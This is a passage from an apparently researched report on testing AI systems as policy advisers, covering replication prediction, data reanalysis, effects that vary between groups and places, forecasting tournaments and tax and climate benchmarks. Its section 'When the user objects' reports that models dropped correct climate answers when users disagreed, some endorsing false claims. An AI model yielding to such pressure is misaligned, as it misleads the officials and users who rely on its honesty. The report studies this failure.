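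With only 41 claims, the drop in the replication rate could be due to chance, and a team's top fifth contains only about eight claims. The results also include only each team's best entry, chosen after the outcomes were known, which overstates the systems' performance in all three rounds.

The Center for Open Science says that automated prediction must consistently score below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research. A perfectly calibrated system would score about 0.20 if it sorted claims into two equal groups, with about 72% of claims replicating in one and about 28% in the other. More than a quarter of the claims it recommended would still fail to replicate.

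### Human forecasts and mixed markets

People have done somewhat better. SCORE collected human forecasts through repliCATS, where small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates, and Replication Markets, where people traded contracts that paid out according to whether a claim replicated. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports an AUC of 0.76 for both methods. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%, but that difference means little with only 37 replications to check against. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures of 76% and 78%, based on each method's best-performing measure.

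These scores are better than those of the median AI system in the second round, which had an AUC of 0.66 and classified 63% of claims correctly. But the claims differed, and the best systems did about as well as earlier efforts, or better, on some sets of claims.

Human forecasts of replication outcomes are not always this accurate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey forecasts. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one.

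Combining people with AI helped in Ashokkumar and colleagues' tests of simulated experiments, so it might also help predict whether findings will replicate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April 2023 with prediction markets on 30 SCORE claims. Software agents traded alongside researchers for 12 hours, and the final price served as the probability that the claim would replicate. The agents were simple trading programs that had learned from 402 earlier replications, not language models.

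When the agents traded alone, they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. Their prices stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, so they barely distinguished between claims. Chakravorti and colleagues emphasize that the mixed markets had smaller average errors in four of the six fields. But the mixed markets got 16 of the 30 claims right, one fewer than the agents alone. Brier scores calculated from the final prices are 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the agents, both hardly better than always predicting a 50% chance.

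Researchers also traded without agents on 15 of the claims. Their Brier score was 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the mixed markets on the same claims. So adding these agents didn't make the forecasts more accurate, although 15 claims are far too few to be conclusive. A modern language model that reads the paper could contribute more than these agents did.

### Re-analyzing the original data

An AI system can also check a finding by reanalyzing the data behind it. This shows whether the published result follows from the data, but not whether a new study would produce the same result.

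In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers, claims and data from 180 SCORE studies. For some studies the original data weren't available, so the model used replication data. It wrote and ran its own code five times per study, without seeing the original code. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of them. Its effect size was within 0.05 SD of the original in only 24%, and within 0.20 SD in half. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 came within 0.05 SD in 34% and 31% of studies, respectively.

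Human analysts had already re-analyzed 82 of these studies, so the two can be compared.

| 82 studies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the paper | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 SD of the paper's | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 SD of the paper's | 65% | 66% |

The higher agreement doesn't show that the model was more accurate. The human analysts could choose their own methods, while the model's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper's. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. The claim also stated the direction of the effect, so the model always had the expected answer. Its results hardly changed when it received the abstract instead of the full paper.

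If about half of published findings fail to replicate, a check that confirms 95% of conclusions can't identify most of the failures. It can catch mistakes in data or code, and it costs at most $5 per run. But it needs the data, which SCORE could get for only 24% of the 600 papers it checked, according to the Center for Open Science. AI doesn't necessarily help human checkers either. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that it gave them no measurable advantage.

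A full replication is harder because it needs new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 39 SCORE replications, of which 20 had succeeded and 19 had failed. The agent has to plan the replication, run the analysis on the new data and decide whether the claim held up. Given the replication team's data and code, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. An agent running the smaller GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, about the same as guessing.

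The data already contained the answer, so these scores are not predictions. GPT-5 still got nine claims wrong, possibly in part because the agents had to translate code from other languages into Python, which sometimes changed the numbers. Its accuracy also fell when it had to write the analysis without the team's code.

The agents were much worse at finding new data. Of 19 studies whose replication data were available online, GPT-5 found at least one necessary source for 12 and all the necessary sources for only 3. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better. But if nobody has tested a program again, there are no new data to find, and someone would have to run another trial.

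### When an adviser cites studies as proof

Suppose the Cook County commissioner asks an AI system about mentoring, and it replies that a randomized trial proved the program works, with an effect of 0.25 SD. The trial may be real and the number correctly copied, but the true effect could still be 0.10. Asking for more sources could make this worse. Ten published trials with similar results would make the commissioner more certain, even though the same selection for publication may have inflated them all.

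It helps to ask how large the trial was, whether the researchers had filed a complete analysis plan, and whether anyone had repeated it. An adviser should give the replication's effect size as well as whether it succeeded, because a large replication could confirm, for example, that mentoring works but find less than half the original benefit.

The commissioner shouldn't multiply every published effect by 0.4, the ratio of SCORE's medians. In SCORE's replications that collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but in those that used existing data it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. A large registered trial with a full plan probably needs a smaller discount than either drop suggests.

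The commissioner could also describe the county's program in detail and ask the system to predict what a large, registered trial of it would find. If the system cites an effect of 0.25 SD but forecasts 0.10, the forecast is the better basis for a budget, because Vivalt's tests support that kind of forecast and the cited effect has not been adjusted for the chance that it won't replicate.

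## Effects that differ between people and places

An accurate, replicable trial result can still mislead a county because a treatment effect is an average. Researchers call effects heterogeneous when they differ between groups of people, places, or ways of delivering a policy. An AI system could forecast the average perfectly and still recommend a program that harms some participants, or one that works in one county and fails in another.

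A hypothetical evening course raises yearly earnings by $1,000 for job seekers without young children but lowers them by $1,500 for parents of young children, who have to give up shifts to attend. The average effect depends on how many of these parents enroll.

| | Without young children | With young children | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on yearly earnings | +$1,000 | −$1,500 | |
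| Share of participants in County A | 70% | 30% | +$250 |
| Share of participants in County B | 50% | 50% | −$250 |

A large trial in County A would find an average gain of about $250, and a model that predicted $250 would look very accurate. If the county then enrolled 1,000 people in the same proportions, their total earnings would rise by $250,000 a year. Enrolling only the 700 without young children would raise total earnings by $700,000 a year. If County B copied the program because of County A's trial, the program would make participants there poorer on average, even though each group responds the same way in both counties.

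### Differences between people

Researchers can address this by measuring the effect for each group separately, but that takes a much larger trial. If a trial has two groups of equal size, the standard error for each group is about 1.4 times the overall one, because each estimate uses half as many people. The difference between the two effects combines the sampling errors of both, so its standard error is twice the overall one. In the $1,000-a-month cash trial, the standard error on weekly hours was 0.63, so comparing two halves of the sample would give a standard error of about 1.3 hours, as large as the effect. Researchers would need four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average.

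A model can simulate as many people from each group as a researcher wants, so it might help fill this gap. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in their 2024 preprint. GPT-4 predicted effects with similar accuracy within each demographic group, but it predicted the differences between groups poorly. The raw correlation between predicted and actual differences was −0.01 for gender, 0.16 for ethnicity and −0.03 for political party.

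Correcting for noise in the human data raised the correlations. They may also have changed in the *Nature* version, which used a slightly different archive. In that version's abstract, Ashokkumar and colleagues list bias among the risks they assessed but give no figures for individual groups.

A model can predict effects well within every group and still fail to predict the differences between groups if effects vary much more between experiments than between groups. The table shows the effects of four invented messages, in points on a 100-point scale.

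| Message | Democrats: real (simulated) | Republicans: real (simulated) | Difference: real (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (11) | 10 (10) | 2 (1) |
| B | 8 (9) | 9 (8) | −1 (1) |
| C | 4 (3) | 3 (4) | 1 (−1) |
| D | 0 (1) | 2 (1) | −2 (0) |
| Correlation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 |

The simulation correctly predicts that message A works well for everyone and message D hardly works at all, which is enough for a very high correlation in both parties. A county could safely use it to choose A as a single message for all its residents, but it would not help the county learn which party each message will persuade more.

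Other tests also suggest that differences are harder to predict than averages. In the 154 psychology experiments that *The AI interviewer* describes, GPT-4 recovered fewer interactions than main effects, though those interactions did not necessarily involve demographic groups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better in Shao and colleagues' simulation, where it predicted which people would change their beliefs most. But each profile included how far the person had misjudged public opinion, the error that the message corrected, and this is usually a much stronger clue than gender or party.

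There is less evidence about direct forecasts. Vivalt's questions included some subgroup effects, but the headline errors combine results on those questions with results on average effects. Even a low error on the subgroup questions wouldn't show that a model can predict how effects differ between groups, since the model could achieve it by predicting the average effect well.

### How much data a model can replace

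A county deciding whether to pay for a survey or a trial needs to know how much data a language model could replace. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes measuring this by the "equivalent sample size", the smallest number of real observations from which a conventional algorithm can learn to predict at least as accurately as the language model.

To estimate it, the researchers score the language model on a full data set. They then train the algorithm on small blocks of the same data, test it on everyone outside each block, and average the errors. They repeat this with larger blocks until the algorithm's error is as low as the model's.

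Gao and colleagues tried this with the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They gave GPT-4 a description of each person, such as a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and an engineering job, and had it predict other facts about that person. The data came out in October 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The table gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the value of GPT-4's knowledge, compared with two kinds of algorithm.

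| Prediction | GPT-4's error | Observations, against a random forest | Observations, against a penalized regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | Wrong for 24% | At least 590 | At least 676 |
| Drinks alcohol | Wrong for 40% | At least 41 | At least 59 |
| Hourly wage | Typically $12.50 | At least 17 | At least 20 |
| Smokes | Wrong for 23% | At least 1 | At least 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on smoking and homeownership, but its knowledge was worth hundreds of observations for homeownership and possibly only one for smoking. This is probably because most adults don't smoke, so an algorithm with almost no data can already predict correctly for most of them.

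These are predictions of facts about people, and a policy adviser needs predictions of effects. Gao and colleagues extend the measure to effects that depend on a person's characteristics, but they give only the formulas and do not apply them to a trial. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the policy. In a trial that assigns half the participants to the policy, researchers can get around this by giving each person a score:

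score = 2 × outcome for people who received the policy, or −2 × outcome for people who did not

Within any group of similar people, these scores average out to the group's treatment effect. Suppose people with new health insurance see a doctor five times a year and similar people without it go four times. Their scores average 10 and −8, and the mean of those two numbers is 1, the effect of the insurance. Researchers can then ask a model how much insurance would change a particular person's visits and compare its answers with the scores. Individual scores are very far from the true effect, but this adds the same expected amount to the model's error as to the algorithm's, so the comparison is still fair.

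Equivalent sample size could make a poor model look valuable, because an algorithm needs many participants to learn anything from such noisy scores. For example, when a plain trial of N people, half of them in the comparison group, estimates the average effect, its expected squared error is 4 ÷ N in squared SD units. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, always forecasting zero has a squared error of 0.01. A trial needs 400 people to match that, so a rule that uses no information has an equivalent sample size of 400. A model's equivalent sample size therefore means little unless researchers also report the figure for always forecasting zero.

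The same formula can roughly convert the error of Vivalt's direct forecasts into an equivalent trial size. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145 after subtracting the trials' own sampling error, which made its forecasts about as accurate as a trial of 275 people. Always forecasting zero on the same questions was about as accurate as a trial of 100 people. Large misses on a few papers raised Astra's average error, so most of its forecasts were more accurate than this comparison implies.

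### Differences between places

County B's trouble came only from having more parents, but real places also differ in wages, staff and what people can get without the program. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examines how much this matters, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of international development program. Those evaluations contain 15,024 estimated effects, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design. The effects of the same kind of program varied a great deal between studies, though accounting for the studies' characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation.

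According to an early draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quoted in a forum post of the same title, if one study of a program found a significant benefit, there was a 61% chance that the next result would not be significant. Some of those later studies were probably too small to detect a real benefit, so the figure overstates how often a program that worked in one place failed in another.

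Vivalt later used the 2020 collection to test how well the average of past studies predicts another study of the same program. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations (SD) and the mean error was 0.170 SD. For weekly hours in the $1,000-a-month trial, an error of 0.093 SD would be about 1.8 hours, which is more than the trial's whole effect on hours.

Having more studies helped only a little. The mean squared error was 0.095 for program-outcome pairs with at least three studies and 0.080 for those with at least five. This suggests that the error came mainly from differences between the studies and sampling error in the study left out, and that a few more studies of the same program would not have fixed it.

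Comparing the median error of 0.093 SD with Astra's 0.053 overstates how much more accurate AI forecasts are than past studies, because the older trials had larger effects. Vivalt's adjustment for this amounts to multiplying those effects by about 0.61. Multiplying the median error by the same factor gives 0.057 SD, barely higher than Astra's. Astra's mean squared error is still much lower after the adjustment, so its advantage seems to come mostly from avoiding very large errors.

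The two methods also used different information. Astra read a full plan that usually described the participants and the setting, while the average of past studies used only the kind of program and the outcome. In a comment on the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt declined to give one number for how well results carry over to new places, because the amount of unexplained variation depends on the model used to explain it. For example, an analyst who knew that the evening course hurts parents could predict from County A's trial that it would fail in County B.

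### Evidence from poorer countries

It is still unclear whether AI forecasts are less accurate in poorer countries. Vivalt's 36 papers include trials of Google's AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, savings and health in Kenya, and water use in India, but the headline results pool them with trials from richer countries. The models made fairly good predictions for the four papers with very large effects, including the Khan Academy trial in India, so their success was not limited to rich countries.

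*Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 was less accurate for studies in non-Western settings in a test on 319 field experiments. This was apparently an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' test, and the later version gives little support for that conclusion. Li and Ji found almost no relationship between realism and accuracy across countries, so a county or a foreign ministry cannot identify the countries where simulations are less accurate by checking whether the simulated answers look realistic.

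### Estimating the effect at each site

With enough data on past participants, researchers can estimate a program's effect separately for each site and year. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) did this for American job training programs. They note that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 such programs in a randomized trial.

The "digital twins" in the title have nothing to do with language models playing participants. They are predictions of what each trainee would have earned without the training. To make them, Chetty and colleagues used tax records covering 327 million American adults. Their algorithm, called gradient-boosted trees, repeatedly splits people by characteristics such as past earnings, industry, age and neighborhood, and each new set of splits corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It learned from people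 who had not taken the program. The effect is then:

estimated effect = trainees' average actual earnings − their average predicted earnings without the program

The full method also corrects for systematic errors in the predictions, which makes little difference here. The method calculates the training's effect by subtraction instead of having the algorithm predict it, so it works only after people have taken the course and their later earnings are on record. A county could use it to measure how well last decade's trainees did, but not to forecast the effect of a program that nobody has tried.

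The method's weak point is that tax records don't show motivation. If trainees are more determined than similar people who never enrolled, they might have earned more even without the program, and the estimated effect would include that difference. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomized trials, looking at average yearly earnings two to five years after enrollment.

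| | Result |
|---|---|
| Range of effects in the trials | −$1,188 to $27,303 a year |
| Correlation between the two sets of estimates | 0.93 |
| Typical error of the digital twins | $2,073 |
| Part of that error due to bias | $1,717 |
| Typical error of the trials, from sampling | $2,126 |

The estimates had some bias, and it was statistically significant. But the trials had more sampling error, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Detailed work histories were essential, because with only demographic information the typical error from bias rose to $10,603. When Chetty and colleagues imitated an influential 1986 study, using its simpler method and a much smaller sample, that error was $4,485, which helps explain why economists came to distrust such comparisons.

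Researchers then applied the digital twin method to Year Up United, which gives disadvantaged young adults five months of classes followed by a six-month internship. A randomized trial in 2013 and 2014 had found that the program raised earnings by $9,627 a year, and the digital twins gave an estimate of $10,116 for the same people. Across other years, the estimated effect two years after enrollment rose from $5,198 for people who started in 2007 to $12,000 for those who started in 2017, then fell to $9,077 for the 2022 group. In one city the estimate rose from $3,781 to $13,247 between 2007 and 2022, while in another it averaged $6,783 and did not grow.

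The trial's average effect was a poor guide to the effect at any one site, because the true effects at its nine sites had a standard deviation of about $7,000. The researchers calculated that the digital twins predict a site's effect better than the trial average does when the two differ by more than $1,872, that is, when the site's true effect is more than $1,872 from the average. If the sites' effects follow a bell curve, only about one site in five is within $1,872 of the average.

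Year Up United had larger effects at sites and in years where it placed more trainees in the kind of job it had trained them for. Before it has results of its own, a county could therefore ask whether local employers have agreed to hire the trainees. An AI system forecasting the program's effect should have that information too.

The estimates at sites without a trial call for caution because they depend on bias there being similar to bias in the 37 trials. If Year Up United attracted more determined applicants as its reputation grew, some of the rise since 2007 would be due to the applicants, although Chetty and colleagues calculate that the rise is probably too large to be explained by bias of the usual size. Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, so he has an interest in their success.

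The approach may also be less accurate in other countries. Chetty and colleagues contrast their results with those of Bernard and colleagues (2025), who tested similar methods against trials in developing countries. The bias was large compared with the differences between programs when the methods used the small data sets usually available there. Many workers in poor countries also have informal jobs that leave no tax record, so researchers can't build the detailed work histories that made the American estimates accurate.

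### From a trial to a full-scale program

A program can also change when a government takes it over from the people who tested it. In Vivalt's 2020 collection, programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or nonprofits, even after accounting for sample size. According to the early draft, the smaller academic and nonprofit studies also predicted the government programs' results poorly.

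A program may have larger effects in a research trial than when a county runs it because researchers may hire keen tutors and check every session, while a county has to use the staff it can find. Part of the gap may also come from which studies get published. For nudges, selective publication explained most of the difference between the large effects in academic journals and the small ones in trials by government teams.

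A program can become more effective as it grows. Year Up United's average effect more than doubled in its first ten years of records, perhaps because its staff learned from experience. But the contrast between the two cities shows that this improvement did not occur at every site.

A larger program can also affect people who never enroll. If a course helps 20 people get warehouse jobs, hardly anyone else in a large county will be affected. If it helps 2,000, many of those jobs might otherwise have gone to other residents. A trial's estimate would include the trainees' gains without subtracting the other residents' losses. If some of those residents were in the comparison group, their losses would inflate the estimated benefit. The digital twins don't solve this problem, because Chetty and colleagues assume that one person's earnings don't depend on whether someone else gets the training.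 To measure such losses, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns or labor markets to the program.

A commissioner who asks an AI system to predict the result of a large trial still needs a forecast of what will change when the county runs the program itself. To make that forecast, the system would have to know who will enroll, who will deliver the program and how many people will compete for the same jobs. Vivalt's test compared forecasts with the studies' own results, so it provides no direct evidence that models can predict such changes.

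## Checks on questions that no trial has answered

Governments almost never set national tax rates or police budgets by lottery. A trial of a new national sales tax would also be hard to design, because everyone would pay the tax, leaving no comparison group. So no trial can check an AI system's advice on such policies, but researchers have tested AI systems on related tasks whose answers can be checked. They have entered the systems in forecasting tournaments and compared their answers with those of simulators and tax calculators. When there is nothing to compare a system's answers with, people can still look for contradictions among them.

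### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. Nobody knows the answer when the forecasts come in, so leakage is not a concern.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had likely become as accurate as superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

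Some questions come from templates applied to regularly updated data, such as share prices. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May, perhaps because they can quickly look up how often something has happened before. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too. The July result is more relevant to a government considering a new policy, because such a policy may have few precedents.

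The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. The latest AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to extrapolate, and it warns that extrapolating becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, had people and AI systems predict the same events. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that automated forecasting programs, or bots, also answered. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots, which it had chosen for their accuracy on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score was:

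score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

In 2026 the bots averaged −1.25, slightly behind the professionals, but the gap could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 is equivalent to the bots giving 79% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 80%. A year earlier the bots had averaged about −20, equivalent to giving it 65%.

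Individual professionals had a clearer lead, with nine of the ten beating every bot. But they could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each forecast drew on the group's knowledge. The bots had a smaller advantage. They answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days the professionals had, so they could use slightly fresher news.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. The competition was still running then, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

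The AI systems succeed partly because they do research that people don't have time to do. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. This helps when much of the answer is already online, but there are no results to find for a tax that no country has tried.

Most of the leading systems are also specialized products. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. An official who types a question into an ordinary chatbot doesn't get all of these steps. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized ones.

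Good tournament results may not carry over to subjects where the past is a poor guide. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, before the year ended. AI solved one within months. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

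### Three different forecasts

Forecasters in a tournament predict what will happen, but a government needs to know what its own decision would change. Alexander uses an election to distinguish three tasks: forecasting an event, forecasting it given that something else happens, and estimating that other thing's effect.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures that differ in how the economy is doing before an election, who wins, and how the economy is doing a year later. All the numbers are invented.

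| Economy before the election | Winner | Number of futures | Futures with a weak economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Weak | Government | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Strong | Opposition | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Strong | Government | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The economy is weak a year later in 40 of the 100 futures, so the correct event forecast is 40%. The opposition wins in 50 futures, and the economy is weak afterward in 25 of them, so the correct conditional forecast is 50%. If the government wins, the correct conditional forecast is 30%.

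An opposition victory lowers the risk of a weak economy by 10 points, from 70% to 60% if the economy was weak before the election, and from 20% to 10% if it was strong. Someone who reads the two conditional forecasts above as cause and effect would conclude that it raises the risk by 20 points. Those forecasts are misleading because voters turn against the government when the economy is weak, so the opposition usually takes over an economy already in trouble.

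The same problem arises with police budgets. If cities tend to hire more officers when crime is rising, a good forecaster will predict more crime in cities that increase their budgets, even if the extra officers prevent some of it. A randomized trial avoids this because a lottery decides which cities get more officers, regardless of how much crime they have. Predicting a trial's result from its registered plan therefore means predicting a causal effect, while most tournament questions are only about events.

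Alexander describes a way to get from conditional forecasts to a causal one, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. In the example, the forecaster compares the two winners in a weak economy and again in a strong one, then weights each difference by how likely that economy is:

effect = 0.5 × (60% − 70%) + 0.5 × (10% − 20%) = −10 points

Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

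The method depends on choosing the right circumstances. A forecaster who leaves out the state of the economy before the election gets +20 points again, whatever else the list includes. The list also shouldn't include anything the decision itself changes. If the opposition would strengthen the economy by encouraging investment, comparing only futures with equal investment would hide that benefit.

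### Testing conditional and causal forecasts

In November 2026, Alexander described conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The models it tested are now old. The same people thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

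Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. If the opposition wins, researchers can score the 50% forecast for an opposition victory, but they will never learn whether the 30% forecast for a government victory was right. The predicted effect is the difference between the two forecasts, so a forecaster could do well on every question that researchers can score and still be wrong about effects. Li and Ji found the same problem in simulations that gave realistic answers.

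The institute plans to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and play on from the same point as often as they like. For example, they could raise a city's taxes in 100 replays and leave them unchanged in another 100. If the city revolts in 30 of the first group and 20 of the second, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The standard error would be about 6 points, but with 10,000 replays per group it would fall to 0.6. This works like a randomized trial in which the same city is in both groups.

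Researchers could ask an AI system for all three kinds of forecast about the same games and measure how much accuracy drops from one to the next. Alexander suggests the drop might be similar in the real world, even though real events are harder to predict. A game can't test that assumption. Freeciv also runs on fixed rules that a model can learn, while economists disagree about how a real economy works.

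### Climate policies in a simulator

For policies that affect a whole country or the planet, researchers often use a simulator, a computer model that calculates outcomes from assumptions about how people, markets and nature behave. UNESCO and University College London used one to test AI systems for their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) describes a set of 656 policy questions. The researchers checked the AI systems' answers against En-ROADS, which simulates how policies and technologies affect emissions, energy and warming.

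The models did well when asked how a single policy, such as a coal tax, would affect global temperature by 2100. The best results were 94.5% correct, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). The models did badly on pairs of policies, where they had to decide whether the combined effect would be greater than, less than or equal to the sum of the separate effects, as Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) explains. On average they were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

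Suppose a coal tax alone would prevent 0.20°C of warming and a solar power subsidy alone would prevent 0.10°C. If both would close some of the same coal plants, the two together might prevent only 0.25°C instead of 0.30°C. Predicting their combined effect correctly requires working out how the policies overlap, as well as knowing the effect of each one.

This is a serious weakness because governments usually adopt several policies at once. The contrast with single policies is a little less stark than it looks, because 94.5% is a best score and 33.8% is an average. Some models may also have scored above chance and others below it, which an average would not show.

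A low score against a simulator could also mean that the simulator is wrong. The error that matters has two parts:

AI's answer − truth = (AI's answer − simulator's answer) + (simulator's answer − truth)

The test measures only the first part. Suppose En-ROADS estimates that the two policies together would prevent 0.25°C of warming, but they would really prevent 0.35°C, perhaps because the tax pays for power lines that the new solar farms need. The test would then accept "less than the sum" as the right answer, although the correct answer is "more than the sum". Nobody can compare the simulated temperature for 2100 with the real one until then.

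In this case, the low score is more likely due to trouble with interactions between policies, since the best models agreed closely with En-ROADS on single policies. But a government that trusts En-ROADS has little reason to ask a chatbot to guess the simulator's output, because it can run the simulator or give the AI system access to it.

### When the user objects

For the same report, researchers tested whether 15 models would stick to correct answers on climate questions. They started with simple disagreement, then moved on to claims of expertise and made-up evidence. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

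Every model changed some of its answers when the user disagreed. About eight in ten of these changes came at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence. Some models even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change.

These questions had established answers, so a user could have looked them up. An official who objects to a model's forecast about police budgets has no established answer to check. If the model then changes its forecast, the official may take the change as confirmation that the objection was right. Even a high score on a benchmark that presents each question only once, in neutral wording, won't show whether the model changes its answers when users object.

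A good adviser should still change its answer when someone offers strong new evidence, so it must be able to tell strong evidence from weak. The report tested this too by asking models whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. The strongest models were right 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% on textbook questions.

### Taxes and benefits for a household

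A calculator is a more reliable standard than a simulator because it applies written rules instead of assumptions about behavior. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately AI models calculate American households' taxes and benefits by comparing their answers with those from PolicyEngine's own software. The version of September 30, 2026 covers 46 models, 100 households and 18 kinds of tax or benefit result.

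| Model | Exactly right | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.0% | $0.027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.7% | $0.067 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.1% | $0.002 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | $0.126 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% | $0.257 |

The more expensive models among these five were not more accurate. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest error in Vivalt's test of direct forecasts but came sixth overall, behind a model from the same company that cost about one-sixtieth as much.

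Extended reasoning also affects the scores. The test's usual format switches it off for some Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, which got 84.0% right in that format. When PolicyEngine allowed extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5 got 90.0% right.

At 95% accuracy, a household that needs all 18 results would get about one wrong result on average. An exact-match score doesn't show how serious that error is, because a $20 error lowers the score as much as a $2,000 error. That difference would matter to a family deciding whether to accept a raise that might reduce its benefits.

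PolicyEngine's software can also contain mistakes, and a model that applies the law correctly loses points when the software doesn't. But anyone who suspects a mistake can check the law, which is a big advantage over a simulator of the climate in 2100.

These calculations cover part of the effect of a national tax change. For a proposal to raise a tax credit by $500 per child, a calculator can estimate how much each family would gain if nobody changed their behavior. Adding up the results for a representative sample of families gives a first estimate of the cost. But the calculator can't be used to predict whether some parents would work less or some employers would offer lower wages. A good score on PolicyBench is therefore no evidence that a model could have predicted how much tax revenue would be lost when recipients in the $1,000-a-month cash trial earned less.

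### Contradictions between answers

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to several related questions can all be true at once. It needs no trial, simulator or calculator.

In the election example, suppose a model says that the chance of a weak economy is 50% if the opposition wins, 30% if the government wins, and 55% overall. These answers contradict each other whatever the chance of each winner, because the overall figure has to lie between the other two. If the model also gives each side an equal chance of winning, the overall figure has to be exactly 40%:

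overall chance = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

The same kind of check works for policy effects. In County A's hypothetical evening course, the 70% of participants without young children gained $1,000 a year and the other 30% lost $1,500. Suppose a model predicts both effects correctly but puts the average effect at $600. The two group effects imply an average of $250, which is $350 less than the model's figure.

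Someone who doesn't know the true effects can still work out a minimum size for the model's largest error. If all three answers were within $174 of the truth, the average could differ from the figure implied by the group effects by at most $348. The actual difference is larger, so at least one answer must be wrong by $175 or more, although the check can't show which one.

An analyst can also use the contradiction to improve the answers overall. Making the three answers consistent with the smallest possible sum of squared changes never increases their total squared error. Here, the adjustment lowers the average from $600 to about $380, closer to the true $250. The total squared error falls, even though both group effects move away from their correct values.

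A check can also reveal whether a model gives a conditional forecast in place of a causal one. Its answers are inconsistent if they imply that an opposition victory would lower the risk by 10 points in both a weak and a strong economy but raise it by 20 points for the country as a whole.

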